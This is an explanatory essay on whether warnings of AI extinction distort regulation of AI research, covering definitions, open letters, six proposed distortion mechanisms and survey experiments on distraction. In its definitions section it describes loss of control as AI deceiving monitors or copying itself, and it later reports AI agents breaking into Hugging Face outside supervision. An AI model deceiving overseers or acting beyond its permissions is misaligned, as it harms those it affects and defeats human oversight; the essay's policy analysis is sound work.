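# Does talk of existential risk distort the regulation of AI research? The critics' arguments, what researchers believe, and what follows for policy

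## What is the dispute about?

Since 2023, many well-known computer scientists and the heads of several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly warned that the technology could one day cause human extinction. Some other researchers think the danger is exaggerated or imaginary, and others accept that it may be real but think it is far in the future. Many critics say the warnings do harm by pushing governments towards the wrong rules for AI research and development and away from problems that people already suffer. Critics sometimes add that few researchers share the worry.

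### Terms

An existential risk from AI is a risk that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording comes from one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes. Disempowerment here includes a world in which people survive but can never again correct the course of events. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a news release about ethicists who reject such warnings, cites an older and wider philosophical definition: an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently or drastically curtail its potential". Endless stagnation might count under the wider definition but probably not under the survey's, so two people who give different probabilities may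 partly be answering different questions.

Most of the warnings centre on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, names three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human oversight, for instance by deceiving its monitors or copying itself to other machines. It must also tend to do so. And somebody must deploy it where it can reach important systems, such as an energy grid or a cloud computing service. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the objection to such definitions that people could lose control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything.

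Existential risk and loss of control overlap but are not the same. For example, a person could use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pathogen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the most prominent people warning about AI, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk for the next year or two. Gulf News carried the report.

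Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The surveys define AGI differently, and stricter definitions tend to produce later forecasts. Extinction scenarios usually assume AGI or something beyond it, which is why much of the argument is about when AGI might arrive.

### Rules on building and rules on use

Regulation of AI research and development applies to the building, training and testing of AI systems, however they are later used. A pause is the bluntest form. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model's developer has legal duties. A legislature might require companies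 to report any training run that exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need the state's permission to go ahead. Russell wants such a scheme for AI, modelled on those for aviation, medicine and water supply. Safety duties can also apply before training starts. OpenAI had suggested that independent review might at some point be needed before training, and the institute quoted the remark with approval. An audit is a formal review, by the company or an outsider, of whether a developer follows the standards that apply to it.

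Rules on use apply to whoever deploys a finished system and do not restrict how it is built. An example would be a law that forbids employers to reject job applicants based on an automated score unless a person has looked at the file. The law would apply equally whether the score came from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) or a simple program from twenty years ago.

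The disagreement over whether to focus on existential risk or present harms does not line up neatly with the choice between regulating AI research and regulating AI use. Bengio and colleagues include limits on AI systems' access and permissions, which are rules on use, among the decisions policymakers face over loss of control. Meanwhile, some of the sharpest critics of extinction talk want to regulate developers. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) argued in its statement against the pause letter that companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Someone can therefore criticize the warnings without opposing the regulation of research, so the two positions should be considered separately.

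### From the 2015 letter to September 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, drafted its first well-known open letter on AI in January 2015. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed. They praised what AI might do against disease and poverty and called for research on how to avoid its pitfalls. An accompanying twelve-page list of research priorities ranged from jobs, privacy and self-driving cars to machines that might escape human control. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, circulated the text to find common ground between people who feared superintelligent machines and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided press coverage of the dangers was damaging the field. He found it, but on a modest request: the signatories asked for more research, which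 almost no researcher opposes, and not for restrictions.

The signatories of the pause letter of March 2023 wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. They denied that this meant a halt to AI development in general. They also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by early May, including those of Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. That figure is a poor guide to opinion. The institute acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that not every signatory fully agreed with the letter, and that some names on the list before its wide release were false and malicious additions.

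Researchers objected to the letter within days, including some whose work it cited. Its first footnote listed "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four replied through DAIR. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned those parts out. They wanted action on harms that were already happening: exploited workers and mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They blamed the neglect of these harms on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Mitchell also complained, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful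 than GPT4".

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, which calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed it at its release, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The brevity helped people with quite different views to sign together, but it also means that a signature reveals little about what the signatory wanted governments to do.

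The replies followed the same pattern as in March. Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had urged readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June, Nature, a leading scientific journal, made the same objection in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that people can worry about two things at once, and Brauner and Chan (2023) argued similarly in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME that August.

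The argument flared up again in September 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents, operating outside human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and a senior colleague there backed him and gave his own estimate of the probability. Despite these changes, the objections that Gulf News reported were familiar. Sceptics said that frightening claims make AI look powerful and worth investing in, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Others said that talk of extinction distracts from lost jobs and discrimination by machines.

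Four parties do most of the arguing:

- Researchers who warn, such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell, want governments to act before the dangerous systems exist.
- Researchers of present harms, such as Gebru, Bender and Mitchell, also want regulation, and want it aimed at what companies are doing to people now.
- Opponents of regulation fear that rules will stifle innovation or hand the lead to a rival country; President Donald Trump has said he does not want restrictions that leave the United States second to China.
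- AI companies turn up on several sides. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out, Meta's leaders did not. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, on the ground that less cautious rivals would take over, and in July of the same year its chief executive joined more than 1,000 technology workers in calling for a coordinated slowdown.

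### Four claims

Critics of extinction talk often make several claims in one breath. Four of them need separating:

1. The distortion argument: talk of existential risk makes AI regulation worse than it would otherwise be.
2. The prematurity argument: it is too early to regulate for existential risk, because the systems that could cause it do not exist or are far off.
3. The claim that the risk is overstated: an AI catastrophe is much less likely than the people who warn of it suggest.
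4. The claim that the concern is rare: few AI researchers share it.

These claims call for different evidence. Testing the distortion argument requires looking at which laws passed or failed and who lobbied for them. The prematurity argument depends on how fast AI advances and how long good rules take to write. Whether the risk is overstated depends on the machines and the people who deploy them. A survey can measure how many researchers are worried.

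People do accept some of these claims and reject others. On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that recent advances may have made it more likely that a future system goes rogue and kills everyone, but denied that the matter was urgent. They argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors were that dangerous, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since the executives had not, the three argued, they presumably believed the danger was some way off, and existing harms should come first. The three also made a version of the distortion argument when they said that the rules industry leaders proposed would cement those leaders' own power. None of these arguments requires the risk to be small. Their inference from "some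 way off" to "not urgent" is open to question, though, because a distant danger can be urgent if the defence takes years to build. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this point in its press release, where he compared AI with pandemics before COVID-19 and insisted that it was not too early for guardrails.

Russell accepts the factual premise of the prematurity argument. He told AFP that his existential fears do not concern current systems, but he wants licensing now. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, said in the same report that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable. This puts him close to the view that the risk is overstated, but he also wants governments to regulate, in an "agile" way, as development speeds up.

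The claim that talk of existential risk distorts regulation covers several complaints, some of which contradict each other. Nature's editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". An opponent of regulation is more likely to complain that the same image frightens legislators into regulating too much. Both can say that talk of extinction distorts policy, but one would want more regulation and the other less. Someone who thinks the risk is very high could also agree that such talk distorts policy, if they expected panic to produce bad laws.

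The number of worried researchers settles less than either side tends to assume. A list of 350 signatories shows that the worry extends beyond the fringe, but not what share of the field agrees. Surveys can show that within limits, and the estimates they collect diverge widely. Even a firm count would leave the other claims open. Price and Connelly, who say only that "some (though by no means all)" leading scientists have raised the alarm, argue that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They cite the handful of engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers overruled the engineers, who turned out to be right. The comparison is too generous to the people who warn about AI, as Price and Connelly partly concede, because the Challenger engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody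 has yet built the system that the AI researchers fear.

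## How is talk of existential risk said to distort regulation?

Critics who say that talk of extinction makes AI laws worse have at least six mechanisms in mind, and they often conflate several of them. Each mechanism would affect the laws differently.

### Distraction from present harms

The simplest mechanism is competition for attention. Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money, so whatever they devote to a hypothetical catastrophe is unavailable for harms that AI already causes. Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender list some of those harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They argue that company laboratories publish junk science, people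 who fear extinction cite it, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios. One of their examples of junk science is OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, which nobody outside the company could test because OpenAI would not disclose the data.

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, called the pause letter "misdirection" from measures such as transparency about training data and legislation on where and when people may use language models, in 2023 remarks reproduced in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*. Mittelstadt and Wachter, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, argue that the environment is neglected too, since data centres use a great deal of water and companies do not publish how much.

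If these critics are right, we would expect bills on present harms to stall when talk of extinction surges, and grants for work on discrimination or surveillance to shrink as grants for work on catastrophe grow. Survey experiments can test whether readers lose interest in present harms, but not whether a parliamentary committee runs out of time to address them.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument as formal premises and judged it largely unsupported. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) Their main objection is that attention is not fixed, so concern about one danger can increase concern about another. Price and Connelly agree and add that some near-term dangers, such as AI help with weapons of mass destruction, are found only when people monitor the newest models closely. Brauner and Chan argue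 that work on today's problems could also help prevent extinction.

This answer works better for public concern than for legislation, because a committee working on frontier models has less time for automated hiring. People with different concerns may also want different measures. Swoboda and colleagues concede that someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove bias from their training data, which may look useless to someone worried about loss of control. Distraction is therefore most plausible when the two camps want different clauses in the same bill, and least plausible when they want the same measure, such as audits.

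### A race for an all-powerful machine

Nature argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, partly because of international competition. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, every country wants to have such a machine first, so governments become reluctant to slow down their own companies, and the competition makes conflict with AI weapons more likely. On this account, warnings about AI promote it to political leaders as well as investors.

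Events in September 2026 fit parts of this story. A commentary in GZERO Media noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending cash quickly ahead of their planned share sales. President Trump rejected new rules, saying that whoever wins in AI wins altogether. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushed regulation would mean losing "the race to China", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

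However, Trump also called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax". He believes AI is powerful enough to decide which country dominates, but not that it will kill everyone. The first belief does not depend on the second, so a company can encourage it by promising to cure cancer, without mentioning extinction. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about money. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT's success prompted both the investment and the worry. They also note that some catastrophe scenarios involve only a modest AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, rather than an all-powerful one.

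The argument therefore works only if warnings of extinction give officials a reason to race that ordinary boasting does not. They could, because an official who believes that a technology might destroy the world has an extra reason to keep a rival from getting it first, much as physicists who feared a German atomic bomb urged the United States to build one. We would then expect officials to cite the danger itself when they argue for faster development. If they cite only growth, jobs and military advantage, that is evidence of a race, but not evidence that talk of existential risk caused it.

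### Future risks in place of accountability

Some critics think companies encourage talk of the distant future because it protects them from legal trouble now. Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, and bases his case on a comparison with tobacco.

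Kayser-Bril argues that when AI executives say their products could one day end civilisation, they make documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggest that only the makers can control what they have made. This reverses a tactic that the tobacco industry adopted in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than dispute the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their answer to every proposed restriction. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril notes that Meta and YouTube still used the tactic in a court case in March 2026, when their experts said that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident.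 His precedent for the AI strategy is Elon Musk's hyperloop, a high-speed transport system that existed only in theory. He says Musk promoted it in 2013 to block plans for a real railway in California.

His political evidence comes from Brussels. A 2021 European Commission document on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

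The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the talk caused the retreat. Ordinary industry complaints about red tape are a rival explanation for what happened in Brussels. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles on AI policy for signs that companies were bending regulation to their own ends, and for the stories people told to justify it. The most common story, in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. These researchers are at least as hostile to the companies as Kayser-Bril is, yet they describe the Commission as adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act. Their percentages are rough, because they drew a quarter of the articles from a collection they had assembled to illustrate the problem, and the two people who labelled each article agreed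 completely on only 21 of the 100 before discussion.

The strategy would also be dangerous for a company. Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives who frighten the public are likely to get more regulation, including regulation of what they sell today. Tobacco firms, for example, never told Congress that cigarettes were deadlier than anyone suspected. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which looks more like suppressing alarm than spreading it. This point is weaker than it seems, because a company can talk freely about hypothetical extinction while silencing staff who know about particular defects.

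It also doesn't prove much that the executives who signed the pause letter went on training models, since they may have been insincere or each may have been unwilling to stop alone. A more useful test would compare what a company says about the future with what it lobbies for now. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists copyright and surveillance among the legal questions that existential talk helps companies to avoid. A company that warns of extinction in public while privately working against laws on both is behaving as Kayser-Bril predicts, but the charge of deflection is hard to sustain against a company that accepts those laws.

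### Rules that only the largest firms can meet

Opponents of regulation usually suspect that companies want rules. Their argument rests on the theory of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his view that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. It also says that AI regulation is likely to be captured because the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

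The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose a licence to train AI models costs $5 million in lawyers, audits and paperwork. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the licence, whereas a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The licence would therefore cost the big company little and remove many of its competitors. Voters would not normally support such a barrier, but the fear raised by talk of extinction gives them a reason to. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested at the White House that the government should license those it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran a smaller rival, Stability AI, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat", as The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* reports.

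This can happen without anyone lying. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies an old model called "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers quietly support the ban because it removes their legal competition. The Baptists here are the researchers who sincerely fear AI.

The suspicion returned when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down and Altman and Musk agreed. National Review's editors, quoted in The Week, said they were "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation". Will Thibeau, a former executive at the software company Palantir, warned of an Anthropic and OpenAI "duopoly", according to Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026). Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI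 Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) said that Amodei wants rules because he is better placed than any upstart to shape them. The GZERO Media commentary added that a coordinated slowdown would also suit companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres.

Some critics on the left share the worry. Techdirt's writer compared the proposals with the aftermath of Facebook's privacy scandals, when politicians told Facebook to guard people's data better instead of giving people control over it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that exaggerating the danger would lead companies to lock down their models further, which would make it harder for outside researchers to fix real security problems.

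The most direct reply is that legislators can exempt small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. The start-up in the example above would then pay nothing. A newcomer that wanted to compete at the frontier would eventually have to comply, but by then it would be spending so much on computing that $5 million would hardly matter. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* adds that challengers as well as incumbents have asked governments to intervene, which challengers would have little reason to do if intervention helped only incumbents. Even with an exemption, a licensing office could still favour the firms it knows. But whether a safety rule protects incumbents from competition depends mostly on its threshold and compliance costs,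 so a critic has to examine the draft, not just point to a rich company's support for it.

There is also evidence that industry influence is more likely to weaken regulation than to produce rules that burden smaller rivals. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They defined capture more broadly than Stigler did, as any policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, so a law that lobbyists have gutted counts too. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. They described attempts in Europe to raise the compute threshold in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced, which is the opposite of what a company would do if it wanted the law to burden its smaller rivals. Most of them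 did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Seventeen interviews cannot settle the matter, and the experts were describing their fears rather than measured effects. Still, Wei and colleagues are right to add that some people who complain of capture have interests of their own. An investor in start-ups, for example, gains if legislators come to see every safety rule as an attempt by OpenAI to hold back competitors.

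Regulatory capture may not require a new law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is wary of a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage rather than create new barriers to competition.

### A small group sets the terms

Nature's editors also complained that the extinction narrative allows "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" to dominate the debate over risks and rules. If a machine might soon outwit humanity, the people who build such machines seem the obvious ones to consult, while a sociologist who studies welfare offices or a union that represents warehouse workers seems to have nothing to contribute. Legislators then hear about the problems engineers notice and the remedies they prefer.

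The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks this happened in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm, was 27, and Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked why Coxon's opinion about the fate of humanity should carry special weight. They assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Ball blames a myth that Silicon Valley has cultivated for years, in which a few brilliant men create things nobody else can understand.

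Johnson illustrated the political effect when, asked about new rules, he said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write them than the people working at the frontier, and that any regulation should be a partnership with the companies. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed* reports the exchange and two replies. Representative Ted Lieu pointed out that by this reasoning Congress could never regulate medicine or aeroplanes. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, accepted that people should heed the executives' warnings but wanted legislators to take advice from independent researchers and the communities that AI affects most.

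Technology companies do have a prominent voice in discussion of AI. Birhane and colleagues cite one analysis in which company representatives supplied 67% of the quotations in the New York Times' coverage and civil society groups supplied 6%. They also cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which none of the 25 most-quoted sources came from civil society. In 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, interviewees identified agenda-setting, which means shaping which questions policymakers consider at all, as a channel of industry influence.

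None of these figures isolates the effect of talk about extinction. Journalists also quote executives about product launches, and Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries simply because they are rich and powerful. They cite tobacco and energy, where executives dominated while playing down the risks. The signatories of the extinction statement were more varied than Nature's description suggests, since they included academics, politicians and campaigners who had no product to sell. To show that the narrative itself narrows the debate, critics would need to find that legislators call fewer outside witnesses, or witnesses from fewer fields, for hearings about catastrophe than for hearings about ordinary harms.

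A more general version of the complaint also applies to the critics. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compared manifestos from three camps: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and scholars who emphasise present injustice. It concluded that each camp's story could narrow the range of policies governments consider. Someone who sees AI only as an instrument of inequality may overlook a pathogen risk, and someone who thinks only about superintelligence may overlook a biased welfare algorithm.

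### Fear and hasty law

The last mechanism is panic. Frightened voters demand action, legislators act before they understand the problem, and the resulting law is too broad and hard to repeal. The Washington Post's editors made this argument in a September 2026 editorial, which The Week quotes in *Will AI end humanity?* They said that people who work on AI have no "special knowledge" of machines that do not yet exist, and feared that the warnings would push Congress to overregulate a promising technology. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025.

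Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He says there is no "one" AI to regulate, only a tool with different applications in fields such as medicine, commerce and security, each with its own rules. He claims support from both Trump and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a critic of big technology companies. Khan said that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from laws that already apply to AI, but in the same post she wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Her concern is that officials will neglect enforcement, which is closer to the argument about distraction than to Lind's case against a comprehensive AI law.

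The main concern of an essay in New Humanist is damage to democracy. People who think that time is running out look for shortcuts, and emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. The essay proposes that legislators debate AI laws in public and keep them narrow, open to challenge and reversible. The British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, fall short in one respect because no act of Parliament or Congress created them, though so far they have only made recommendations. The EU's AI Act does better, but it has no sunset clause, which would make the law lapse on a set date unless legislators renewed it.

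In September 2026 House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI rules, the sort of haste that worries these writers, but the companies' chief executives ended up agreeing to voluntary controls at the White House. The quieter practice of reviewing models before release may be a better example of what New Humanist warns about. The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* reports that the American executive branch has done this since June 2026 and used "a heavy hand" with two of Anthropic's models. It also reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, now worries that the pendulum could swing too far. So one can take the danger seriously and still expect panic to produce bad laws.

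It is also possible to reject the panic and still want laws. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) describes extinction as far from an expert consensus and blames recent incidents with rogue AI on ordinary engineering flaws. It still urges Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially, clarify who is liable for harm and pay for testing. If people who reject the panic recommend such rules, the rules are not overregulation just because frightened people also support them.

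How much overreaction to accept depends on the policy. Price and Connelly borrow a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price and Connelly want AI policy to resemble the emergency room. That seems right for a duty to report accidents, which does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A ban on research, or a power to seize computers without a court order, is more like a conviction, and its supporters should meet a higher standard of proof.

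### Too few rules or too many?

The six mechanisms would not all lead to the same laws. The differences are easier to see in a table with one column for rules on today's products and another for rules on building frontier models.

| Mechanism | Rules on today's products | Rules on building frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Too few | No clear prediction |
| Race | Too few | Too few |
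| Deflection by companies | Too few | Voluntary or vague |
| Capture by incumbents | No clear prediction | Too costly for small firms |
| Narrow group of advisers | Blind to harms that engineers miss | Whatever the group prefers |
| Panic | Possibly too broad | Too many, too soon |

Several of these claims can be true at once. A legislature could license the training of frontier models and never get round to a law on automated hiring. That would be capture, because the established laboratories would face fewer competitors, and also distraction, because a job applicant rejected by a biased program would have no new remedy. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* describes a similar arrangement, in which companies appear to call for regulation while "lesser" technologies escape it. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, complains that calls for AI regulation conflate use with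 development. He thinks that regulating use is feasible and already under way, but that regulating development is much harder.

Other combinations are contradictory. Warnings of extinction cannot, on balance, both discourage Congress from regulating frontier developers and lead it to regulate them too strictly. Both pressures may exist, with some members fearing China and others fearing AI, but the result then depends on which is stronger. If they are about equal, the law may be much the same as if nobody had mentioned extinction. But both effects could occur at different times. A government might refuse all rules for years because of the AI race, then pass a sweeping law in the week after a disaster. The GZERO Media commentary predicts such crises and expresses hope that one will lead to regulation.

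A critic who can invoke any of the six mechanisms can explain any outcome. A weak law can be attributed to companies deflecting attention, and a strict one to companies seeking protection from competitors or to public panic. For a distortion argument to be worth testing, critics have to specify which rule the talk affects and in which direction. For example, someone who thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI want licensing to shut out competitors should expect them to lobby for low thresholds that catch smaller firms. If they lobby instead for thresholds that only they would cross, that counts against the theory.

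## Is there evidence that it distorts regulation?

Distraction is the easiest of the six mechanisms to test, because it implies that when people hear more about extinction, present harms should get less public concern, newspaper coverage, legislative work or money. Researchers have to measure each of these separately. They have studied public concern best, and have mostly not found the predicted drop. There is less evidence on newspapers and legislators, and the least on money.

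Counting bills or articles over time isn't enough to show whether talk of extinction distorts regulation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few months before the pause letter, and drew attention to every kind of AI problem. Bills on discrimination could have multiplied after 2023 even if there would have been more without talk of extinction. An experiment avoids this difficulty by randomly assigning who reads the warnings.

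### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five news headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

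Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause, "or be capable of causing", various problems, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. Study 2 therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

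The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
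| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
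| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the last seven effects is negative, whereas all of them should be if the headlines distracted people. That one comes from Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to have a somewhat smaller impact, and it narrowly missed significance. A critic could fairly call that a hint of distraction. But Study 3 found no such effect, and it had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The only significant effect on immediate risks was in Study 1, where reading about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too.

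Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading the headlines about existential risk. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although existential harms could include everyone's death. This suggests that they did not take the scenarios literally or that a ten-point scale is too coarse for the comparison.

The experiments have limits that matter for regulation. Participants could rate both kinds of risk as high, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose between them. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of coverage. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably already seen the extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure rather than the warnings' full effect since 2023. Study 2 also asked about support for AI policies, but the main article gives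 results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by someone who worries about extinction, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to chatbots, rightly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create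 a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long, which is another reason to doubt that they crowd out present harms through public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the panic argument is weaker too, because legislators would face less pressure from frightened voters. But they wrote before the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed how the public responds.

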